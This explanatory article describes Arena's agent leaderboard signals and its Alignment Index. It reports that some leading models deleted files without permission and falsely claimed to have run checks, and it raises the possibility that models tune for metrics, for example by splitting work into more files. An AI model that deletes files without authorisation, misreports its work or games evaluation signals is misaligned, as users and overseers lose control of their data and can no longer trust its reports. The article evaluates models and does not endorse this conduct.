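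Bold text is less likely to influence a recorded action than a vote, but someone still has to decide what the action means. Arena's first measure of steerability counted how often a model fixed a mistake immediately after the user corrected it. Suppose that in 100 turns each, model A makes 20 mistakes and fixes 18, while model B makes two and fixes one. A would score 90% and B 50%, although B's users had far less to correct. On 30 September Arena began scoring every turn it could judge, so that being right the first time also counts.

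Two weeks later, Arena replaced a similar measure of how quickly models recover from failed commands, because it gave no credit to models that made no errors. The old rules also counted some successful tests as failures. Arena now has an LLM judge decide which commands failed, and says many models' scores shifted as a result. Defining an outcome badly can therefore cause errors as serious as those from voters' poor judgement, though Arena can correct a bad definition and recalculate the old scores, which it can't do with a careless vote.

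Developers may also learn to tune for these signals. A model could get more downloads by splitting its work into more files, and a user may stop making corrections because they have given up. On 18 November 2026, Arena combined its signals into an Agent Arena Index. Using several signals makes such tuning harder, since a trick that improves one may worsen another.

The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on 8 October, records failures that a voter would easily miss, such as unauthorised actions and false reports of finished work. It covers 27 models and 90,000 agent sessions. Arena found that newer models generally behaved better, but even leading ones sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have done checks that they had not done.

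A false claim of having checked something can win votes because it makes an answer more reassuring. Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the best models on the index, but only Opus 5.5 was in the top 15 of the text ranking in November. Someone choosing an agent to reorganise a company's files could easily pick a worse one by relying on the chat votes.
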